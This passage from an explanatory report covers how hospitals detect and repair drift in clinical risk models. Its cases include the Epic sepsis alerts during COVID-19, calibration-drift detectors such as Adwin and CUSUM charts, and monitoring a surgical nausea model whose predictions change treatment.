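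Cancelled operations cannot explain the whole increase. If the only change had been the loss of 3,525 patients, none of whom would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The actual rate was 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as sicker than they were.

Alert counts alone can't show whether the patients were sicker or the model had become less accurate. Suppose that 12% of alerts were right before the pandemic, or about 114 of the 953 a day. If the new patients were sicker and the model was as accurate as before, about 164 of the 1,363 later daily alerts would be right. If there was no additional sepsis, only 114 would be right, or 8.4%. Even in the first case, false alerts would rise from 839 to about 1,199 a day, so the nurses could have been right to complain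 even if the model was as accurate as before.

A hospital needs outcome labels to separate the explanations. Among patients who scored between, say, 6 and 10, it could compare the share who developed sepsis before and during the pandemic. A similar share would suggest that the patients were sicker, while a lower share during the pandemic would suggest that the same score now meant a lower risk of sepsis. The hospital should also make the comparison separately for patients with and without COVID-19. Reviewers would need the outcomes of about 1,100 alerts from each period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a sepsis rate of 12% from one of 8.4% at the 5% significance level.

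The sepsis labels may also have changed. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, which researchers often use, a patient has a suspected infection if staff take a culture of blood or another body fluid and give antibiotics. If doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution, some of those patients would count as septic without having a bacterial infection.

Later evidence somewhat favours the second explanation. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of nine hospitals in which the model's discrimination was similar for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. But similar discrimination doesn't rule out poor calibration, and a model that overestimated COVID-19 patients' risk would have produced too many alerts. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that, among the same nine hospitals, the model did worse where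 sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses. Both explanations could be true, because an influx of very sick patients could have produced more correct alerts and also made the model less accurate.

Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert might prompt the wrong action for a patient with COVID-19, a problem that accuracy figures would not reveal.

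### Switching everything off

Switching the alerts off completely is the bluntest fail-safe mode, because it removes correct alerts along with false ones for every patient. In principle, Michigan could instead have raised the threshold from 6 to 8, or withheld scores only for patients unlike those the model was built on. A higher threshold would help if the model still ranked patients well but flagged more of them than nurses could see, though it would help much less if the model no longer ranked them well. The advantage of switching everything off was that it didn't require knowing the cause of the problem, which nobody knew in April 2020.

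Neither the letter nor the 24-hospital study describes anything that replaced the alerts. Staff presumably relied on their own observations, so how much patients lost depends on how often the alerts had given staff information they didn't already have.

The first substantial evidence on this came a year later, when Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on patients from outside the data used to build the model. It covered almost 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, according to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, give the validation's main results as an AUROC of 0.63 and, at the threshold of 6, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At that threshold, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis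 cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. DHInsights links these results to the pandemic, but the data are from before it, so the model was already weak when COVID-19 arrived.

Kamran and colleagues then tested how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians acted. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The AUROC was 0.62 for all scores up to the time the patient met the criteria, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for scores from before the first such order. The positive predictive value of those earlier scores was 5%, so a patient with an alert was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the model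 used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rose after a doctor had already begun to worry.

Patients therefore probably lost little when the alerts stopped, though there is some evidence against this. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study at another institution, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began. They consider the study highly prone to bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and the hospital may have started to record milder cases. Michigan did not yet have either of its own studies in April 2020, so it switched the alerts off without knowing how much protection they gave.

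A hospital that has switched off a model also needs a way to decide when to switch it back on. Michigan was well placed to do this because it had stopped only the alerts. The model evidently kept running in the background, since Kamran and colleagues had scores up to December 2020. A hospital that keeps its model running this way can compare the scores with outcomes at no risk to patients, and restore the alerts once accuracy and daily alert volume meet limits it has set in advance.

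The alerts eventually returned. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's second version in which Michigan took part, reports that every site was using the first version for live alerts before it switched to the second. Michigan's data for the second version begin in November 2024. The study doesn't report when the old alerts had returned or what test they had to pass.

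### Causes and remedies in the 2021 letter

Finlayson and colleagues use the Michigan case to introduce a checklist for hospitals, and call it an extreme example because many shifts are more subtle. They sort the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives a real case for most of them:

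- **Technology.** A model that predicted deaths in intensive care deteriorated suddenly when the hospital changed its data management software, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The remedy is to check how each input maps to the new system, and to retrain the model if necessary.
- **Population and setting.** The AUROC of a model for rheumatoid arthritis fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one. The letter suggests running a model silently at a new site first, then retraining it on local data.
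- **Behaviour.** After the US government's Medicare programme introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight. Hospitals should ask clinical and administrative staff about such changes in advance and retrain affected models.

COVID-19 belongs to the second group, under new diseases and other "black swan" events. The letter recommends temporarily deactivating the model or retraining it in these cases, depending on the cause. This advice is sensible, but the cause was the hardest thing to establish at Michigan.

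The letter assigns much of the detection to clinicians, who should notice when a model's predictions conflict with their own judgement. A governance committee should make it easy to report these conflicts and tell clinicians what it did in response. The committee should also monitor accuracy and calibration automatically. The checklist is based on past failures, and the letter includes no test of whether hospitals that follow it catch problems sooner.

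### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition, and each health system can refit it to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

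Wong and colleagues tested locally tuned copies of the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7% to 14%. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's could get far too many alerts or far too few. The results leave out patients who became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic considers scores from that period unreliable. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

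Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy silently at Mass General Brigham in 2024, on 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. For Sepsis-3, it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, a clear improvement on the first version. But it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores recorded before the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

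Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. They tested the version without local tuning. It had an AUROC of 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. When judged hour by hour, on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it had an average AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method gives a higher AUROC partly because it ignores false alerts set off by patients who developed sepsis much later, even though nurses still have to respond to those alerts.

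Wong et al. and Tuttle et al. both examined muting, in which the system sends no further alerts about a patient for eight hours after an alert. Wong et al. found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts and recommended it. In the Tufts data, it lowered the average AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alert suppressed a later correct one. Muting in effect switches off alerts for one patient for a short time, which can include the hours when that patient most needs them.

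It is hard to say how the new version would perform after another sudden change in patients. Dutta and colleagues calculated its performance week by week and found no drift, but they had less than six months of data, which included no new epidemic. Their weekly measures covered how well the model ranked patients and identified those with sepsis, but not whether its calibration held. The model's scores aren't probabilities (a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk), so a hospital that wants to monitor residuals must first estimate the risk each score represents among its own patients.

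## A detector for predictions that no longer match outcomes

Calibration can deteriorate for years without anyone on the wards noticing. A well-documented case is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports its performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average predicted risk was 7.6%, so the model was overestimating deaths by a factor of 2.7.

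A control chart of total deaths could have caught this, but it would miss errors that cancel out between healthy and frail patients. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a drift detector that compares predictions with outcomes across the whole range of risk. The team built it at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

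### A calibration curve that moves

Analysts usually plot observed event rates against predicted risks once, from a batch of past patients. Davis and colleagues instead keep a calibration curve that changes whenever a new outcome label arrives. A simple curve of this kind is

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the model's prediction, q is the curve's estimate of the real risk, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is 0 and b is 1, then q equals p and the model is well calibrated. With b at 1, a negative a means that the model's risks are too high throughout. A b between 0 and 1 means that its predictions are too extreme.

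The curve learns by online stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small correction after each patient instead of refitting the curve to all the data. In its basic form, with y for the outcome and η for the step size, the correction is

a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) × logit(p)

The residual y − q is the difference between the outcome and the curve's estimate, not the model's prediction. Suppose the curve starts at q = p, the step size is 0.01 and a patient has a predicted risk of 10%. The curve's estimate for such patients rises from 10% to about 10.5% if the event occurs and falls to about 9.95% if it doesn't. When one in ten of these patients has the event, one rise and nine falls roughly cancel out. When two in ten do, the rises outweigh the falls and the estimate climbs towards 20%.

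A large step size lets the curve follow a change quickly but also makes it fluctuate more by chance. The Vanderbilt system uses Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size as data accumulate.

The system then records each patient's calibration error, |p − q|, which is the distance between the prediction and the curve. This error is much less noisy than the patient's residual because it stays near zero while the model is well calibrated.

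### When recent errors exceed earlier ones

The detector monitors these errors with adaptive windowing, or Adwin, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. According to the documentation of CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, Adwin keeps a window of recent values, splits it at every possible point into an older and a newer part, and signals a change if the means of the two parts differ by more than a statistical bound for any split.

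Say the older part has n₀ patients with a mean error of ē₀, and the newer part has n₁ patients with a mean error of ē₁. Davis and colleagues use a one-sided version, which signals only when errors have grown:

ē₁ − ē₀ > ε

A common form of the bound is

ε = √(2σ²L / m) + 2L / (3m)

Here σ² is the variance of all the errors in the window, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, and L = ln(2 ln(n) / δ), where n is the total number of patients. The hospital chooses δ, and a smaller value makes the detector less likely to raise an alarm.

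Take a window of 4,000 patients, split into 3,000 older ones with a mean error of 1 percentage point and 1,000 newer ones with a mean error of 2 points. Let the standard deviation be 1 point and δ be 0.05. Then m is 750, L is about 5.8, and

ε ≈ 0.0012 + 0.0052 = 0.0064

The means differ by 0.010, so Adwin signals. With δ at 0.001, ε would be 0.0102, and the same difference would be slightly too small to trigger a signal.

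The bound also depends on how many patients have arrived since the change. With δ at 0.05 and 300 newer patients, ε is 0.016, which is too high for the detector to signal. It would need about 540 newer patients. A hospital that scores 1,000 patients a month would take about 16 days to reach that number, plus the time the curve takes to move and the wait for outcome labels.

After a signal, Adwin drops the older part of the window. While nothing changes, the window keeps growing, so old data remain available for comparison, which should help with slow declines like that of the amiodarone reminder. But Adwin compares the model only with its own past, so a large error that is constant from the beginning may never cause a signal. It also compares only averages, which stay the same if the errors shift from one group of patients to another of the same size.

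Adwin has a mathematical limit on false alarms, but the limit assumes that successive values are independent. Calibration errors measured against a moving curve are not independent, because each patient's error depends on a curve shaped by previous patients. Treating δ as a setting to tune on a hospital's own past data is therefore safer than treating it as the actual probability of a false alarm.

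### Results on simulated and archived data

Davis and colleagues report that the system accurately detected calibration drift in simulations and in case studies with real data. In the simulations, the windows it returned after a signal consisted mainly of patients from after the drift began. Simulations are well suited to measuring detection delay and false alarms because the researcher decides when the drift starts. In real records, nobody knows when it started, so it is often impossible to tell whether a signal was late or false.

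Five years later, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) reported a longer test of the same detector in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using 1.7 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They trained three models on data from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then replayed the records from 2014 to 2023, using the detector to trigger repairs.

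All three models drifted. The system recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Four of these 12 recalibrations came in 2014 and four in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates. Some of the 2014 recalibrations may have corrected flaws present from the start, since in 2013 data held back for testing, the mortality and pneumonia models already predicted 8% to 9% more events than occurred.

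The repairs kept the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models stable but did not restore their accuracy, the share of patients they classified correctly. The repairs restored both calibration and accuracy for the readmission model but reduced its sensitivity to below its original level. This is probably because readmissions had fallen from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, so the unrepaired model overestimated risk and put more patients above its threshold. It then identified more of the real readmissions but also gave more false alerts.

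Davis and colleagues mainly studied whether patient groups fared equally well. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for everyone, but more for Black patients than for white patients. The repairs improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap, and they improved the model's calibration more for men than for women. The researchers link this difference between men and women to sample size, since men accounted for about ten times as many operations. A detector that pools all patients is likely to miss a fault confined to a small group, and a repair fitted to the pooled data may not suit that group.

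### Choosing a repair

According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the system warns health IT teams about the model and identifies data they can use to update it. In the worked example, those data would come from the 1,000 newest patients. The system does not put the model into a fail-safe mode, so clinicians keep seeing faulty risk estimates until someone repairs the model or switches it off.

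| Repair | What it changes | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | Multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor | The event has become rarer or more common, but the model is otherwise sound |
| Intercept and slope | Also spreads predictions out or draws them together | Predictions are too extreme, or too close to the average |
| Flexible recalibration | Fits a curve instead of a straight line on the logit scale | The error differs between low, middle and high risks |
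| Refitting | Estimates all the model's weights again | The inputs now relate differently to the outcome |

For EuroSCORE in 2011, an intercept correction would multiply the odds by roughly 0.35, which is the odds for the observed rate (2.8%) divided by the odds for the predicted rate (7.6%). A predicted risk of 30% would fall to about 13%. This correction is enough only if the model overestimates the odds by the same factor at every level of risk. If the predictions are too extreme instead, the slope needs correcting. A slope of 0.8 with no change in the intercept turns a prediction of 90% into 85% and one of 10% into 15%.

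*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* reports the recalibration of a model tested on patients from a new setting. Before recalibration, the calibration slope was close to 1, but the actual odds of kidney injury were about 1.4 times the predicted odds. Recalibration reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 3 percentage points to 0.8.

Correcting a model's intercept or slope cannot change the order in which it ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive. If the ranking has become worse, the model needs refitting, which requires far more data because it estimates every weight instead of one or two numbers. Staff need to look for the cause before choosing either repair, because neither is the right response to a broken data feed. Recalibrating around a broken feed would make the average look right while individual patients' risks stayed wrong.

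*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019) presents a test for choosing the simplest adequate repair to a model. In simulations, the test generally recommended no change when nothing had shifted, an intercept correction when the event rate had changed, and refitting when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome had changed. On real VA data, however, small samples led it to recommend simpler repairs than later performance justified. This is a problem for a fast detector, because the sooner it signals, the less patient data there is for repairing the model.

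Simple repairs often work well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 survival model that was updated on the latest 2,000 patients whenever its calibration error passed 0.03. Correcting the intercept alone did almost as well as correcting the slope too. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration beat the other strategies it tested, including refitting.

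Frequent recalibration can harm a model that was well calibrated. In simulations with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method left the model worse calibrated than doing nothing. Each update fits some of the chance variation in recent data. A false alarm from a calibration detector can therefore make the model worse as well as waste an analyst's time, which is a good reason for the repair procedure to include the option of leaving the model unchanged, as the Vanderbilt procedure does.

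### Whether the drift matters to patients

A statistically clear change in calibration may have no effect on treatment. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 5%, it will treat a patient whether the prediction is 40% or 60%. A change from 4% to 6% is much smaller, but it changes whether the patient is treated.

Decision curve analysis measures this. For a treatment threshold t, the net benefit in N patients is

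net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold reflects how clinicians weigh the two kinds of mistake. A clinician who treats at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts for 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth of a true positive. Analysts plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve and compare it with the curves for treating everyone and treating no one.

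*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) applied this method at two German hospitals, a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. Researchers, many of them from the software company Dedalus, trained models at each hospital to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury. They tested the models on later patients, from 2018 to 2021 in Nürtingen and from 2019 to 2021 in Bad Oeynhausen.

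None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC between years. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis in Nürtingen, and slightly for sepsis in Bad Oeynhausen, but not for kidney injury at either hospital. The researchers suspect that the labels caused these shifts, because they identified delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which depend on coding habits, but kidney injury from standard criteria based on laboratory values. A calibration detector would signal both when patients change and when only the way staff record diagnoses changes.

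Net benefit did not differ significantly between any two years at the thresholds the researchers considered relevant. This is probably in large part because the calibration curves in Nürtingen departed from the ideal line at high predicted risks, while the alert thresholds were only 2.4% for delirium and 2.7% for sepsis. Patients with high predictions would have set off an alert anyway.

In Nürtingen, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The increase began before the pandemic, and the researchers link it to the growing amount of data in each patient's record. If the model caught 90% of sepsis cases in both years, false alerts rose from about 104 to 157 per 1,000 patients.

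At a threshold of 2.7%, missing one septic patient counts as much as about 36 false alerts. With that weighting, the net benefit fell from about 12.2 to 10.6 per 1,000 patients, a loss of 13%. Nürtingen averaged about 14,600 cases a year, so the difference in net benefit between two years has a standard error of roughly 1.4 per 1,000. A loss of 1.6 is well within chance variation at that size, but the study doesn't rule out a real decline. Decision curve analysis also gives every false alert the same weight, so it would not reflect nurses starting to ignore alerts because there were 50% more of them.

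Another weakness of the study is that discharge codes don't show when a condition began. The researchers counted an alert as correct if it appeared at any time during the stay, even if doctors had already made the diagnosis. The results are therefore decent evidence that a calibration shift can be harmless at a particular threshold, but weaker evidence that these models stayed useful.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a national VA algorithm for identifying patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death performed worse over time between 2016 and 2021, with pronounced changes during the pandemic. It also reports shifts in a palliative care quality measure used in VA reporting, because the measure depends on identifying these patients correctly.

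### Newer detectors and the missing live test

Recent work has concentrated on false alarms. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that testing calibration daily at the 5% significance level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the expected number is about 18. The paper proposes a monitor that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A hospital could set that probability at 5% for the model's whole working life, though a stricter limit generally means that a real failure takes longer to detect.

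*A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a simpler alternative. The test sorts patients into fixed groups by predicted risk and keeps four running totals for each group: observed events, expected events, variance and number of patients. In simulations, its false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% after 100,000 patients, and it detected a model with a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients.

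The totals accumulate from the day of deployment, so years of good predictions can make a recent failure harder to detect. The paper therefore recommends restarting them every month or quarter. With a 5% false-alarm rate, monthly tests would give one false alarm about every 20 months. Adwin adjusts its window automatically instead of using fixed periods, but its false-alarm rate is harder to predict.

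It is hard to find an evaluation in which a detector like Vanderbilt's monitored a live model and staff acted on its signals. The 2025 study used archived records, and the two 2026 papers rely largely on theory and simulation. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compared fixed schedules in a five-year simulation and found monthly retraining as good as weekly. It did not test retraining triggered by a fall in performance, which it leaves to future research.

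A live test would be harder than a replay because clinicians would act on the predictions. If they treat a high-risk patient early and prevent the complication, the outcome label records no event, and a correct prediction looks like an overestimate.

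## A surgical nausea model whose predictions change the treatment

Nausea and vomiting are common side effects of anaesthesia. Risk models can help clinicians decide which surgical patients should have antiemetics, the drugs that prevent these symptoms. But when clinicians act on the predictions, they also change the outcome labels, an effect researchers call performativity.

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk of vomiting without extra treatment, but their true untreated risk later rises to 60%. Clinicians treat all of them, which halves the risk, so 30% vomit. The average residual is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 10 percentage points when it actually underestimates the untreated risk by 20.

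More data would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion. Among 1,000 such patients, the model predicts 400 events with a standard deviation of about 15.5, so 300 events gives a z-score of −6.5. If the hospital then recalibrated the model to predict 30% for this group, and clinicians treated only patients with a predicted risk above 35%, they would stop treating the group and 60% would vomit.

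Comparing the model's current errors with its past errors doesn't reveal the failure either. Before the change, treatment cut a 40% risk to 20%, so predictions and outcomes were 20 points apart. Afterwards they were 10 points apart. The Vanderbilt detector signals only when calibration errors grow, so it would miss this failure. The gap also depends on how many patients clinicians treat. If they treated a random two-thirds of the group, 40% would vomit and the model would look perfectly calibrated.

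Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, developed a drift detector for this problem and tried it on a nausea model. The team came from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and the US Food and Drug Administration. Their detector is a type of cumulative sum chart that uses only data from the patients who did not receive the extra treatment.

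### A cumulative sum chart by hand

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), which keeps a running total of small departures, in 1954. For a yes/no outcome y and a predicted risk p, a chart that looks for a rise in risk follows the recursion

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + y − p − K)

and signals when C(t) exceeds a control limit H. The allowance K pulls the sum back towards zero while the model is right. The usual choice for K, according to Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, is half the smallest shift that the user wants to detect quickly.

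Take untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, and suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise to 60%. K is then 0.1. A patient who vomits adds 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the sum, and one who doesn't takes away 0.5, though the sum never falls below zero. With H at 2, ten patients might go like this:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
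| Vomited | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C(t) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The chart signals at the tenth patient, but a limit of 2 is too low for real use because it would give a false alarm about every 74 patients. It would detect a rise to 60% after an average of 16 patients. With a limit of 4.5, false alarms would come about every 800 patients, but detection would take an average of 40 patients.

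With H at 2, the chart would take an average of 286 patients to signal in the treated group, in which 30% vomit. That is almost four times as many as when nothing is wrong. The chart is least likely to signal in the group whose untreated risk has risen.

### What the untreated patients can show

Treatment does not affect untreated patients' outcomes, so their residuals have the right sign. If clinicians randomly chose 100 of the 1,000 patients to leave untreated, about 60 would vomit, compared with the 40 the model predicted, giving a z-score of 4.1.

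In practice, clinicians mostly leave patients with low predicted risks untreated, rather than choosing at random, and the mix of untreated patients changes as clinicians' trust in the model changes. This makes overall measures of accuracy unreliable. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, a chart of the overall misclassification rate gave far too many false alarms after clinicians' trust changed, even though the model had not become worse.

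The proposed solution is to monitor calibration, which compares patients who have the same predicted risk. This method still needs some high-risk patients to remain untreated, but having only a few matters much less. It also requires one of two assumptions.

The first assumption is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same predicted risk, treated and untreated patients must have the same average risk without treatment. This holds if clinicians decide whom to treat from the prediction alone. If they also consider something in the record, such as whether the patient smokes, the chart can compare patients who match on that too. The assumption fails if clinicians rely on something not in the record, such as a patient's account of being sick after a previous operation.

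The second is time-constant selection bias, which allows untreated patients to differ from the others as long as the difference stays the same at each level of predicted risk. Suppose the risk without treatment is 40% across a group but 35% among the patients clinicians leave untreated. If both figures rise by 20 points, to 60% and 55%, the chart shows the full rise. The gap might stay constant if clinicians always treat patients who report past sickness and use the model only to decide about the rest. But if clinicians became more selective as the risk rose, the risk among untreated patients might reach only 45%, and the chart would show half the rise.

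### Summing scores against a moving limit

The hand-worked chart looks for one kind of change, a rise of a chosen size. Feng and colleagues instead add up scores. A score is the slope of the log-likelihood of a patient's outcome with respect to the size of a possible change in risk, measured at no change. In the logistic version of their method, it works out as the residual multiplied by each variable in the monitoring model. If those variables are a constant and the prediction f, each untreated patient contributes two numbers:

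y − q and (y − q) × f

Here q is the risk for a patient with that prediction, estimated from the outcomes of earlier untreated patients. Both sums average zero until something changes. The first moves away from zero when patients at all levels of risk get worse. The second can do so even when high-risk patients get worse and low-risk patients improve by the same amount, which would cancel out in the first.

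Nobody knows in advance when a change will begin, so the chart tries every possible starting patient s up to the current patient t:

C(t) = max over s of ( |Σ(y − q)| + |Σ(y − q)f| )

with both sums running from patient s to patient t. The absolute values mean that it can detect falls in risk as well as rises.

A sum that can start anywhere tends to grow even if nothing is wrong, so the control limit has to move as well. The computer simulates outcomes many times for the patients who have actually arrived, assuming nothing has changed. It then sets the limit, called a dynamic control limit, so that a planned share of the simulated series cross it. If a hospital accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over 1,000 patients and spreads that chance evenly, about 100 of 10,000 simulated series should cross for the first time in each 100 patients. Because the simulations use the real patients' predictions,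 the limit adjusts when clinicians begin to treat more of the high-risk patients.

The chart needs a first batch of patients from a period when the model's performance was stable. In the simulations, small batches raised the false alarm rate above the intended level.

### Trust and retraining in simulations

Feng and colleagues simulated three levels of clinician trust. At medium trust, the chance of treatment equalled the predicted risk, so a patient with a 70% risk had a 70% chance of treatment. At high trust, that patient's chance of treatment was 99.4%. A hospital would have to score about 330 patients with a 70% risk at medium trust, and about 16,000 at high trust, to see 100 who were not treated.

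When the change in risk was greatest among high-risk patients, greater trust in the model delayed detection. The score-based chart still did better than a rival chart that gives more weight to untreated patients who were likely to be treated. At high trust, an untreated patient with a 70% risk would count as about 160 people, so a few outcomes would dominate the total. The rival chart detected nothing in that setting, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities, which a hospital would not know.

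Over-trust in the model does not always slow detection. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, also simulated a change that affected patients at both extremes of risk. Over-trust made little difference in that case, because low-risk patients remained untreated and their outcomes revealed the change. Over-trust is therefore most concerning when a hospital expects the model to fail for patients whom clinicians nearly always treat.

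The 2022 version also tested how monitoring interacts with updating, using a model that retrained itself every 10 observations. After a large change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations. The chart needed few patients to detect a change of that size, but retraining needed many more to correct the model. Partial repair therefore delayed the alarm, which would leave patients with poor predictions for longer. After a smaller change, the chart signalled in fewer than half of the runs because retraining had often restored calibration first, so the lack of an alarm was good news. Feng and colleagues describe this interaction as a competition between monitoring and updating.

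Retraining alone can also cause alarms. When nothing had changed in the simulated patients, a regularly retrained logistic regression set off the chart at close to the intended rate of 10%, but gradient-boosted trees did so in 19% of runs. The trees did not stay well calibrated from one update to the next, even though each update included a recalibration step.

### The test on surgical patients in San Francisco

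The real data were 2,434 records from UCSF's part of a multi-hospital anaesthesia registry. Feng and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on operations from January 2018 to May 2019. It predicted nausea and vomiting from facts known before surgery, such as age, sex, smoking status, blood tests and a standard score of general health. They left the model unchanged, used 200 patients as the reference and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm.

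The chart signalled in late 2020. In the 2022 version, Feng and colleagues note that the sum had begun to climb in May 2020, so if the change began then, detection took about half a year. They offer three possible explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave antiemetics, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and infection with the virus had affected many patients' general health. The chart can't show which of these was responsible, and the team did not establish it.

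The test replayed archived records of patients whose clinicians had not used the model. The clinicians chose treatments by their own judgement, so the test includes the usual problem that treated and untreated patients differ, but not the feedback from prediction to treatment that the method is meant to handle. There is also no independent record of whether or when the model failed.

The department's change in antiemetics is a further difficulty because the "untreated" group included people who had one drug. The researchers counted patients as treated only if they had at least two from a list of five. If the department began to give one drug more often, vomiting could fall in the untreated group with no change in patients' underlying risk. A new policy could also change which patients stayed in the group, which might break both assumptions.

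In a second test, the team retrained the model every 10 observations and began monitoring in October 2020. The chart did not signal, and the model's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still poor. (The 2022 version gives 0.59 to 0.63.) The researchers see these results as evidence that a model can keep learning safely inside a monitoring system, but the lack of a signal is weak evidence that retraining kept the model calibrated. The reference patients for this test came from July 2019 onwards, a period that includes May 2020, when the first chart began to climb, and a change is harder to detect when the reference already contains it.

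### Other ways to monitor the same model

A hospital could instead build a model that predicts each patient's risk with and without treatment. In the opening example, it would have predicted 20% for treated patients. When 30% of them vomit, the average residual is +0.10, which shows that risk has risen, even if clinicians treat everyone. But the model must estimate the effect of treatment correctly, which is hard to do using records in which clinicians chose whom to treat.

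*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a model of this type. Its example model predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, and the treatment is a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. The paper considers three things a chart could check, each with data from routine care or from patients whom the hospital assigns to treatment at random.

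| What the chart checks | Assumptions with random assignment | Assumptions with routine care | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share of positive and negative predictions that are correct | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Can miss a fault confined to one group; routine care also needs an initial study of whom clinicians treat |
| The same shares within chosen patient groups | Positivity | Positivity and conditional exchangeability | Needs the same initial study, more data at the start and a good choice of groups |
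| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any chosen group | None | Conditional exchangeability | Harder to interpret, and may signal because of a fault in a very small group |

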